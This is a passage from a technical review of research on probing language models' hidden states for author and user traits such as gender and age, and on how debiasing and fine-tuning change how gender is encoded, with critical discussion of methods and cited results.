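| Reddit posts | gender | 1,453,512 | 79% men |

Trustpilot is a review site, and the reviewers in this dataset stated their gender and age. Lauscher and colleagues left out anyone between 35 and 45 to keep the two age groups clearly apart. Fitocracy is a social network for people who exercise. The researchers sampled 20,000 posts from each of the four larger collections.

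The researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each text and trained a two-layer neural network to predict the author's group. They trained every probe five times from different random starting weights. They also measured description length, which is shorter when a probe can learn the labels from fewer examples. The two methods gave consistent comparisons between models. They used CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or not, as a comparison task.

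CoLA was the easiest task overall, and the easiest author trait to predict was the gender of public figures on Facebook, with an F1 of 80.68 for RoBERTa large. The F1 for the gender of members of Congress was only 57.32. Lauscher and colleagues attribute the gap to formality, since people may reveal less about themselves in official writing. Topic differences could also produce this gap, because members of Congress write about similar topics, while other public figures may work in very different fields.

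The newer DeBERTa v3 models clearly beat RoBERTa on CoLA, which tests grammar, but RoBERTa large did about as well as DeBERTa large, or better, on author traits.

Lauscher and colleagues also compared RoBERTa-style models trained on different amounts of text. Increasing the training text from 1 million to 10 million words raised F1 by 2.61 points on average. The next two tenfold increases added 1.98 and 0.30 points, and the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words added 8.56. They concluded that models need very large amounts of text to learn about author traits, and that the learning curve had not flattened.

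That conclusion depends heavily on the last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, because the curve was almost flat between 100 million and 1 billion. The 30-billion-word model is the original RoBERTa base, which isn't part of the same series as the smaller models. Those were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's training text also included news and web pages. Web text is closer to Reddit posts and product reviews than an encyclopedia is, so some of the 8.56 points may come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

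### Weak trends across layers

In most models, higher layers gave somewhat better scores, for example for age on Trustpilot and gender on Reddit. The rise was small compared with the variation across the five runs, so these curves don't justify naming a best layer. CoLA scores rose much more with depth.

In DeBERTa v3 base, probes on the lower layers often did better than probes on the upper ones, the reverse of the usual trend. Its multilingual version showed the same reversal on the English texts, while in multilingual versions of RoBERTa the upper layers did better, as usual. Lauscher and colleagues suspect that the training method matters. DeBERTa v3 is trained to detect replaced words, whereas RoBERTa is trained to fill in missing ones.

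They also probed copies of RoBERTa large that other researchers had fine-tuned for six tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering. Scores for author traits stayed the same or fell, mostly in the last 5 to 10 of the model's 24 layers. They had expected some of this training to strengthen author traits, because knowing who wrote a review can help in judging its sentiment, but fine-tuning on sentiment analysis made the gender of public figures harder to predict. By contrast, fine-tuning on CoLA raised CoLA scores from layer 5 upwards.

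The probes support the claim that the information is harder to extract from the fine-tuned layers, but not Lauscher and colleagues' stronger claim that it was overwritten. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment is a reason for caution, since one classifier could still detect a trait that another no longer could.

### Topic or style?

A probe that predicts an author's gender or age may have picked up only what people write about, rather than how they write. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found that topics differed clearly by gender and age among 1,500 people from 75 countries who chatted with language models. Men were more likely than other users to bring up machine learning, sport and music, and women were more likely to bring up recipes and travel. Younger people talked more about searching for jobs, and older people more about elections.

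Description length can't rule out that a probe is using topic to predict an author's gender or age. Topic is easy to extract from hidden states, so a probe that relies on it will learn quickly and have a short description length.

Dayanik and Padó (2021), in *Disentangling Document Topic and Author Gender in Multiple Languages*, measured how much gender classifiers rely on topic. They collected 1,518 TED talks in German, Spanish, French and Turkish translation. Women gave 26% of the talks on science and technology and 36% of the others. They trained BERT classifiers to predict the speaker's gender, then compared the classifiers' scores on the two groups of talks. A large difference suggests that the classifier uses topic as a clue.

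| Language | F1 for gender | Difference between topics |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.4 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 6.6 |
| German | 70.8 | 6.0 |
| Turkish | 70.4 | 8.8 |

French grammar often marks the speaker's gender. A woman says *je suis née ici* ("I was born here") and a man says *je suis né ici*. The French classifier could use such endings, while the classifiers for the other three languages seem to have relied on topic. When Dayanik and Padó used adversarial training to stop the classifiers from using topic, gender prediction failed in every language except French.

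These classifiers were trained end to end rather than as probes on a frozen model, but a probe can also rely on topic. Volunteers had translated the talks from English and may have replaced much of the speakers' style with their own, so the experiment may exaggerate how much gender prediction depends on topic in original writing.

The most direct control would be to select equal numbers of texts by men and women for each topic, then train the probe on some topics and test it on others. The topic would then give no information about the author's gender, so any score above chance would have to come from style or from direct statements such as "as a mother". Removing those statements would leave only style. SocioProbe has no control of this kind.

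When balancing is impractical, researchers can change the text or the training. In *Bleaching Text*, van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues (2018) hid most of the topic by replacing words with more abstract features, and found that gender prediction then transferred better across languages. *Topics to Avoid* (2019) estimates the topics in a collection and trains a classifier to ignore them. In identifying writers' native languages, the classifier learned to use stylistic features instead of topical ones. Conditional probing with each text's topics as the baseline could also help, because it would measure what the hidden states add to those topics.

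Two recent experiments come closer to isolating style. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version had more, and the other fewer, of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we" instead of "I". Human judges found that 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original task.

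In Llama 3.2 3B, a linear probe told the two styles apart with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5, and it stayed above 96% through layer 28, the last layer. Topic can't explain this, because each request appeared in both styles. But the probe detected a style that GPT-4 had exaggerated on purpose, and nobody knew the gender of the people who wrote the original requests. Accuracy at layer 0 was at chance, which is puzzling because an average of the input vectors should already show whether a text contains words like "maybe".

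Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied individual authors instead of groups. They used versions of ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, trained to match academic passages by the same author. Topic was little help because the non-matching passages came from the same field. Linear probes could predict features such as average word length, punctuation and the frequency of "the" at every layer, and did so about equally well in all of these versions. If gender and age show up in similar features, the flat curves in SocioProbe are to be expected.

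However, decodable style features did not guarantee good performance. One version of the model found passages by the same authors four times as often as another, although probes scored almost the same on both.

### Uneven groups, repeated authors and binary labels

Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts, so accuracy would be misleading there. F1 is safer, but there are several ways to calculate it, and *SocioProbe* doesn't specify one in its description of the method. If the samples kept the original proportions, a classifier that labelled every public figure a woman would have an F1 of about 40 averaged over the two genders, but about 80 for women alone. The score of 80.68 would be far better than this in the first case but barely better in the second. A baseline score for each dataset would show which case applies.

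A probe might also learn to identify individual people. Politicians and celebrities post many times, so the same person's posts could end up in both the training and test sets. The probe could then associate a particular senator's writing style with that senator's gender. Lauscher and colleagues describe random starting weights and an 80/10/10 split of the posts, but they don't mention keeping each author's posts together. The low score for members of Congress suggests that identifying individuals did not help much there, though it may have helped with other public figures.

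All the gender datasets use only the labels "man" and "woman", so the study provides no evidence about non-binary authors, and a probe trained on them has to assign everyone to one of the two groups. Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their findings to hold with finer categories, but they had no suitable data to test that. The age task is similarly coarse. It leaves out everyone from 35 to 45, which makes it easier, and success at it doesn't mean that a probe could estimate someone's age in years.

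### Users of newer models

Since 2024, researchers have shifted from studying people who write posts and reviews to studying people who talk with chatbots. Some of the probes trained on chatbot conversations are almost perfectly accurate, but their accuracy depends heavily on where the conversations came from.

A trait is much easier to decode when the user states it than when it must be inferred from their writing. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained linear probes for age, gender, race and socio-economic status on introductions such as "I am a 16-year-old" and on others that gave no personal information. In all three models tested, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, accuracy reached 100% in the first half of the layers. This shows that the models represent what users say about themselves.

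They then applied the probes to conversations in which simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. When users gave no personal information, stereotypical topics shifted the probes' predictions towards the associated group, especially for gender and race. For some groups this happened even when users stated a different identity, for example when a user who said he was a man talked about designing clothes. Changing the topic changed how the model represented the same user, so the effect of topic is not only a flaw in the probe's training data.

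A probe that gets a user's gender or age wrong may still accurately measure what the model believes about the user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that the relevant question is often who the model believes the user to be. Self-reported labels can't show this because they describe the actual person.

Probes also score highly on role-played users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents an interface that displays a chatbot's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. The paper's linear probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat played users with particular traits.

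Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether those probes found anything that wasn't obvious from the wording. He compared them with a text-only baseline classifier that counts character and word n-grams.

| Trait | Chance | Probe | Text-only classifier | Text-only classifier, tested on another model's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
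| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | no data |
| Socio-economic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

The text-only classifier did about as well as the probes. The last column gives its scores when trained on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested on users played by Llama 2 Chat. These lower scores suggest that some of the clues were habits of the model playing the user. Garg points out that Llama may still form a picture of its users, but these conversations can't establish that because their writers made the traits visible on purpose. The comparison doesn't separate topic from style either, since counts of words and characters capture both.

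Probes for a writer's nationality face a related problem. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write 270 research article introductions as a British or Chinese academic. A linear probe identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy at layer 18 of 35. They took hidden states only from the generated text, but each generated token could attend to the prompt, which stated the nationality. The probe may have detected that instruction rather than a national writing style. Consistent with this, they found no significant differences between the two groups in the linguistic features of the full texts.

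Chatbots may also keep such information after the user changes the subject. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted personal traits of previously unseen, synthetic authors from part of the fixed-size memory that some newer models carry through a conversation.

Scores are much lower for real users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports results for probes on every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 34,500 English conversations with people who had described themselves in a questionnaire. No participant appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising individuals. The probes generally beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers. The best F1, averaged equally over the groups, was around 40 when the probe chose among all the groups for a trait, and around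 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size.

Scores were highest for English proficiency, which directly affects spelling and grammar. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits from the conversations. It beat the baseline of always naming the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. It scored 58.6 against the baseline's 49.8 for gender, but 33.0 against 59.7 for education. Many of these conversations were short exchanges on topics the researchers had suggested, so longer and more personal conversations might reveal more.

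## Decoding the gender of the person described, before and after debiasing

An English biography usually reveals its subject's gender within a few words, through a pronoun such as "she" or "his". Described gender is therefore much easier to decode than an author's gender, but a high score is harder to interpret because the probe may have detected only the pronoun. Researchers have used such probes to measure gender bias inside models and to check whether debiasing removes it from the hidden states or only from the outputs, and the answers depend heavily on how bias is defined.

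### Stated gender, stereotypes and unequal treatment

Suppose a surgeon's biography contains the sentence "She trained in Leeds". The pronoun indicates the surgeon's gender, and a language model needs this information to predict "her" rather than "his" later on. A stereotype is an association that doesn't depend on such information. For example, a model may link "surgeon" with men even in a sentence without a pronoun. Unequal treatment occurs in the output, such as when a program that sorts biographies by occupation recognises male surgeons more often than female ones.

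Bias is encoded when a model's hidden states contain a stereotype, and expressed when the model treats people unequally. Information about a person's stated gender is not itself a bias, but a model can use it to treat people unequally.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured how unequally occupation classifiers treat men and women, using 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They inferred each person's gender from the text, removed the opening sentence that named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. A classifier based on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than there are among the surgeons.

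### Separating stereotypes from stated gender

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to locate stereotypes and stated gender separately in the hidden states of BERT-base, BERT-large and ELECTRA, a related model. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring" and masked the noun, the pronoun or both.

They first measured how strongly each noun shifts a model's choice of pronoun:

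preference = log [P(he) / P(she)] with the noun visible − log [P(he) / P(she)] with the noun masked.

A value of zero means the noun makes no difference, and a negative value means it favours "she". Averaged over the three models, "nurse" scored −1.84 and "carpenter" 0.87. These scores didn't always match the job market. Most salespeople in the US labour statistics were men, but "salesperson" was among the most female-leaning words in two of the three models.

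The probe's input was a difference between two hidden states. For stereotypes, Limisiewicz and Mareček took the hidden state at the masked pronoun when the noun was visible, and subtracted the hidden state at the same place when the noun was masked too. For stated gender, they did the same at the masked noun, with the pronoun visible and then masked. Each difference Δh therefore isolates the effect of revealing one word. The probe computes

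v = s ⊙ (O Δh) − i,

where O is a rotation that both tasks share, s is a list of weights that multiplies the rotated dimensions one by one, and i is an offset. Each task has its own s and i. The prediction is the length of the positive part of v minus the length of its negative part. It should match the noun's preference score in the stereotype task, and −1 for "she", 1 for "he" or 0 for "they" in the stated-gender task. Dimensions with weights close to zero play no part in a task, so comparing the two lists of weights shows how far the tasks overlap.

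At the top layer, predictions of stated gender had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the true values in all three models. For stereotypes, the correlation was 0.95 in BERT-large, 0.88 in BERT-base and only 0.45 in ELECTRA. Predicting stereotypes used between 18 and 80 dimensions, some of which also encoded stated gender.

Because of this overlap, deleting all the stereotype dimensions from ELECTRA's last layer cut its accuracy at predicting masked female pronouns from 62.4% to 28.0%. Keeping those that mattered more for stated gender gave an accuracy of 64.2% and still cut the average squared preference of gender-neutral nouns by about half. The same selective deletion in BERT-base lowered its overall pronoun accuracy from 73.2% to 65.9%. Stereotypes and stated gender are thus partly separable in these models, but removing one can easily damage the other.

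### When a stereotype outweighs a stated gender

In a sentence such as "The woman is a plumber", the stated gender conflicts with the stereotype for the occupation. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) used Dutch versions of such sentences to test a BERT model they had trained from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words. They saved copies of the model during training to see when gender became linearly decodable.

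For each copy, they trained a linear classifier on the final-layer hidden states of gendered words, such as *koning* ("king") and *koningin* ("queen"). They put all occurrences of a word in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising words. Accuracy started at chance, passed 68% by the end of two epochs (passes through the training text) and levelled off at just above 92% after epoch 20. The model's error at predicting masked words also dropped suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, so gender may have become decodable as part of a broader improvement.

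van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, had found a faster and more concentrated development in an English LSTM. Their classifier reached about 93% after three epochs, and a single dimension of the word vectors was enough for about 90%. In the Dutch BERT, the best single dimension gave about 77%, and removing it hardly affected the full classifier.

Klein and colleagues then applied the classifier's gender direction to the profession word in 5,148 short sentences. They counted a sentence as correct if the profession's hidden state fell on the side matching the subject's gender.

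| Subject and profession word | Profession fits the stereotype | Profession goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Man, unmarked word | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, unmarked word | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, word with a female ending | 97% | 83% |

When the subject was a woman in a stereotypically male profession, the hidden state of an unmarked profession word was on the female side of the direction only 9% of the time. A feminine ending, as in *directrice* for a female director, raised this to 83%. The direction therefore reflected the form of the word and its usual associations much more than the subject of the sentence.

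Klein and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't reliably use context to update its representation of gender. Their results may support only a narrower conclusion, because they learned the direction from words that are gendered in themselves. The model could encode the gender of a particular plumber along another direction, or in the hidden state of the word "woman". They also classified professions by the sign of the projection, without the constant that the trained classifier adds, so the dividing line may be in the wrong place. This could exaggerate the lean towards men, but it can't explain why male subjects in stereotypically female professions also scored below 50%. The experiment covers only the final layer, and Klein and colleagues suggest that comparing layers could help separate the effects of word endings from those of stereotypes.

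### Gender across the layers

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used 396,347 of the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues to probe every layer for the gender of the person described. They measured compression with the online code, where a higher value means that gender is easier to extract. Their main comparison covered BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and Jina Embeddings, a newer model used for document search. They also measured every layer in a copy of each architecture with random weights.

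The models differed in their first layers, where BERT-base showed little compression and BERT-large showed high compression. After that, compression in all of the models fell through the middle layers until, usually close to the top, it was well below that of the random copy. It then rose steeply and was highest in the final layer. ALBERT and a smaller Jina model gave similar results.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe this as two phases, in which a model first suppresses gender and then reintroduces and amplifies it. A simpler explanation for the fall may be that training makes surface details, here including the words "he" and "she", harder to extract than they are in a random network, as Jawahar and colleagues found for sentence length. The rise at the end fits the suggestion by de Vries and colleagues that the upper layers turn abstractions back into specific words, since filling in a masked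 pronoun requires gender at that point.

The profile also depends on how a researcher turns a whole biography into one vector, which the paper's description of its method doesn't specify. Before layer 1, the hidden state of BERT's start marker is identical for every text, so it can't contain information about gender, whereas an average over all tokens would already include the pronouns.

Newer models don't clearly share the peak in the last layer. Van Koevering and Field ended some requests to Llama 3.2 3B with the supposed writer's name, either a man's or a woman's, and trained probes on the averaged hidden states to predict the name's gender. Accuracy peaked at 71.7% at layer 5 and was between 61% and 68% at most other layers. The name belonged to the writer rather than to a person being described, but the text stated it outright, as a biography states its subject's gender.

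*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) probed selected layers of several language models to predict whether each model would give a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or neither. Most of the probes did well, and the few weak ones were all in the earliest layers. Asking the models to reason step by step made the answers harder to predict for two models and easier for a third.

### What the compression figures mean

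The paper by Zakizadeh and Pilehvar inverts the compression ratio, defining it as the length of the online code divided by the length of the uniform code. Under that definition, a value of 23 would mean that the probe made the labels 23 times longer to transmit, and a rise would mean that gender had become harder to extract. Their figures and conclusions make sense only if the uniform code length is divided by the online code length, as in Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*.

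With two genders, the uniform code uses one bit per person, so BERT-large's final-layer compression of 23.08 corresponds to about 0.043 bits per person (1 / 23.08). The probe predicts gender with high confidence after very few examples, as expected when the texts are full of pronouns.

This is a problem for the paper's definition of bias. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call a layer biased if gender is significantly easier to extract from it than from the same layer of a random copy of the model. By that definition, a model could count as biased just for encoding whether a biography is about a man or a woman. They argue that a model that encodes gender could use it to choose between job candidates. That is a reasonable concern, but probing cannot show whether the model does so.

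Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, report that a probe identified gender with 90.7% accuracy from the original biographies, and with 68.8% accuracy after they deleted first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mrs". Their test set had equal numbers of men and women, so more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing depended on the deleted words.

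The remaining 18.8 points come from subtler differences. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers on similarly edited biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and still predicted gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. Occupation couldn't explain this, but some remaining words, such as "husband" and "mother", were strong clues. Orgad and colleagues found differences in wording even between male and female nurses. Probing every layer with edited, balanced biographies would test for stereotypes better than the original layer profile.

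Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also claim that larger models store more gender information. Their final-layer figures don't support this, since compression was 23.47 in BERT-base and 23.08 in BERT-large, although BERT-large had higher compression in its first layers. They also say their three bias benchmarks support the claim, but on two of them, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, BERT-large scored as slightly less biased than BERT-base.

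### Debiasing the model

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested four ways to reduce bias:

- Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped, so that "she is a nurse" also appears as "he is a nurse".
- Extra dropout during training may stop the model from relying on accidental associations.
- Orthogonal projection removes a gender direction from the hidden states.
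- ADELE trains small added modules on gender-swapped text and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Developers can use swapped text or extra dropout from the start of pretraining, or add them when they train a finished model further. The timing made a large difference.

| Model | Treatment | Final-layer compression | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | none | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| BERT-large | swapped text in pretraining | 11.98 | 0.083 |
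| BERT-large | swapped text added afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 |
| BERT-base | none | 23.47 | 0.043 |
| BERT-base | extra dropout added afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 |

Using gender-swapped text during BERT-large's pretraining nearly halved compression, while using it after pretraining lowered compression by only 12%. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that developers should intervene during pretraining, because later corrections leave the hidden states mostly unchanged. The comparison supports this conclusion for gender-swapped text in BERT-large.

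Even the most successful treatment left gender very easy to decode, at 0.083 bits per person. This may not be a failure, because swapping genders weakens the link between "nurse" and "she", but "her" remains a good clue to "she" in both versions of a sentence. Training on such text therefore rewards learning the stereotype less, while rewarding tracking stated gender as much as before. The compression figures combine stereotyped and stated gender, so they don't measure how much of the stereotype is left.

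The rise in compression from 23.47 to 24.63 with dropout is a saving of only 0.002 bits per person and could be noise. Across the copies of RoBERTa that Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned, compression averaged 4.1 with the original training data (standard deviation 1.2) and 8.5 with one of the altered datasets (standard deviation 2.4). The result shows that dropout didn't hide gender from the probe, but it is weak evidence that dropout made gender easier to find.

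To check that the treatments worked, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and DiFair. They report improvement on at least two of the three in every case, but in their results ADELE improved RoBERTa only on CrowS-Pairs and made it slightly worse on the other two. CrowS-Pairs is also a doubtful measure of bias on this dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that, for five language models fine-tuned on the biographies, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated less with unequal treatment than some other internal measures did.

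### Debiasing that makes a bias easier to extract

Research on another kind of bias gives stronger evidence that a model can encode more bias even when its outputs look fair. Mendelson and Belinkov studied shortcuts in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the second sentence often follows when all its words appear in the first. A model that relies on this shortcut will wrongly conclude that "The actor thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the actor".

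One of the debiasing methods they tested uses a deliberately weak model to find the examples that a shortcut can solve. The main model then trains on them with reduced weight. Its loss on each example is

−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of only 0.01, while one at 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

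After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT was right on 38.9% of test pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, compared with 74.0% after one version of this method. Yet the compression of a probe that detected word overlap rose from 3.2 to 4.9, and raising γ, which makes debiasing stronger, raised it further. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that resisted the shortcut better also tended to make it easier to extract, although each correlation covered only six to eight models.

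This may be because a model needs to recognise word overlap in order to discount it. The extractability of general linguistic information hardly changed, so debiasing didn't simply make everything easier to extract. However, *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) introduced a method that trains the hidden states directly. This method made several shortcuts harder to extract, while the other methods the paper tested made them easier to extract.

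None of these shortcuts concerns gender, and Mendelson and Belinkov mention social bias only as an area where their finding might be worrying. For gender, whether debiasing raises or lowers compression depends on the method. Compression doubled when Orgad and colleagues balanced the biographies by repeating those of the underrepresented gender in each occupation, but fell by more than half when they deleted names and gendered words.

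### Fine-tuning on occupations

Training a model to predict occupations also changes how it encodes gender, even without debiasing. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base for five epochs on the 28 occupations and probed them again. Compression of gender fell substantially in all three models, most in the last layers, where it had been highest. In many cases it fell below the level of a randomly initialised model fine-tuned on the same task.

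Orgad and colleagues had seen a similar drop in RoBERTa, though their values aren't directly comparable with those of the later study. Compression was 10.12 in the pretrained model, 5.61 in a random one and 4.12 after fine-tuning. Pronouns are of little use for predicting someone's occupation, so fine-tuning does less to keep them easy to decode at the top of the network.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer, the final layer that predicts an occupation from the hidden states. Their probes can't test this, because the study never measured how the classifiers' predictions differed between men and women. Orgad and colleagues had already run a more direct experiment.

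They froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only the classification layer. They measured bias by taking the difference between the true positive rates for men and women in each occupation and correlating it with the share of women in that occupation. A correlation near 1 means the classifier strongly favours whichever gender already dominates a field. The correlation was 0.84 with the original training data and 0.16 when they discarded biographies until each occupation had as many men as women. The hidden states were identical in both cases, so the difference came only from the classification layer.

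### Does compression predict unfair outputs?

A classifier may treat men and women similarly even when gender is still easy to decode from its hidden states. Orgad and colleagues called such debiasing superficial and tested whether compression could reveal it. They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa on four versions of the biographies, then froze it and trained a new classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. The table gives the same correlation before and after this retraining.

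| Data for fine-tuning | Compression of gender | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies seemed by far the fairest method, but most of the bias returned with the new classification layer. The debiased model's compression of 3.57, close to the original 4.12, already suggested that its hidden states had barely changed. This matters because developers often reuse a fine-tuned model for another task.

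Compression was less successful at ranking the models. The last two rows end up almost equal, although their compression differs by a factor of two. But the ranking after retraining matched compression exactly on another measure, the sum of the gaps between men and women over all occupations. Across all the training runs, compression explained 5% of the variation in that sum before retraining and 45% afterwards. In DeBERTa, it explained only 20% after retraining.

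The link was much stronger in coreference resolution, where a model must decide whether "she" refers to, say, the physician or the secretary. Orgad and colleagues measured the gap in performance between sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Compression explained 82% of the variation in this gap before retraining and 71% afterwards. Gender-swapped training data lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and the gap from 6.6 to 2.3 points.

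The two tasks used different probing targets, which may explain part of the contrast. For the biographies, the probe predicted the gender of the person described, which the text usually states. For coreference, Orgad and colleagues masked the pronouns and trained the probe to predict the stereotypical gender of a profession, then tested it on unseen professions. A measure of stereotypes would plausibly predict stereotyped behaviour better than a measure of stated gender would. The tasks also differ in other ways, and each task's runs used only four kinds of training data, so the percentages partly reflect differences between a few groups.

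Evidence from other models is mixed. In the LSTM that van der Wal and colleagues studied, the gender leaning of an occupation's word vector correlated at about 0.6 with its leaning in a sentence-similarity task. But that task also compared hidden states, so it doesn't measure how an application treats people. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* and found that internal and external measures of bias don't necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches between the measures. They compared different models, whereas Orgad and colleagues compared versions of the same one. An internal measure could therefore be useful for checking whether debiasing worked on one model but unreliable for choosing between BERT and RoBERTa.

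How people adapt a model may also matter. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some studies of fine-tuned models found weak or negligible links between internal and external bias, while studies of prompting and text generation found stronger ones. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures for both kinds of bias and found that biases in pretrained language models can carry over when people prompt them to do tasks. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it involves no further training that could make gender harder to extract, as fine-tuning on occupations did.

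## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe finds

To find out whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers remove the information from its hidden states, or change part of the network, and check whether its predictions change. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information seriously damages word prediction, while removing phrase boundaries makes almost no difference, although probes detect both. Recent studies of social bias are harder to interpret. They locate bias in different layers, partly because they measure different things, and most don't test the effect of switching off random components for comparison.

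### Properties the task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on a task that made a chosen property useless, then probed for that property. They used natural language inference, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, since a property with the same value in every example can't help a model choose between the three answers. They also built datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

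On an encoder that averages the states of an LSTM, the tense probe was right 82.8% of the time after the encoder was trained only on past-tense examples and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Across four encoders and three properties, the gap between the two kinds of training was always under three percentage points. Memorised words can't explain the scores, because the key words in the probe's test examples never appeared in its training examples.

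Most of the information came from the GloVe word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the averaging encoder. The GloVe vectors already encoded tense from earlier training on other text, and training on the inference task hadn't removed it. Even the encoders that started from random vectors kept some information that their task didn't require.

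The control is imperfect because the automatic rules for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with an earlier set of labels only 89% of the time, so the selected sentences probably included some in other tenses. The encoders were also simpler than BERT, but a fine-tuned BERT starts with far more information from pretraining than they did, so there is even more reason to expect it to contain properties that its final task doesn't require.

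### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested what BERT-base predicts after it loses access to a property, such as part of speech.

1. Run BERT on text with known parts of speech and keep the final-layer hidden states.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech.
3. Delete the directions that the probe uses from every hidden state.
4. Train a new probe on what is left, delete its directions too, and repeat until a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common tag.
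5. Feed the cleaned hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its predictions with the original ones.
6. Delete the same number of random directions from the original hidden states and make the same comparison.

Deleting a single direction w, a vector of length one, from a hidden state h gives

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

If a word's hidden state is h = (3, 1) and the probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 2.6, and removing the component along w leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08). Then w · h′ = 0, and the same is true for every other word, so a probe that looks only along w can't tell words apart. A probe with twelve labels uses up to twelve directions, and each round of removal deletes all of them. One round is rarely enough because hidden states can hold the same information along several directions, and coarse part-of-speech tags took 22 rounds to remove.

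BERT could see the words in this first experiment, so it normally predicted them with about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
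| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

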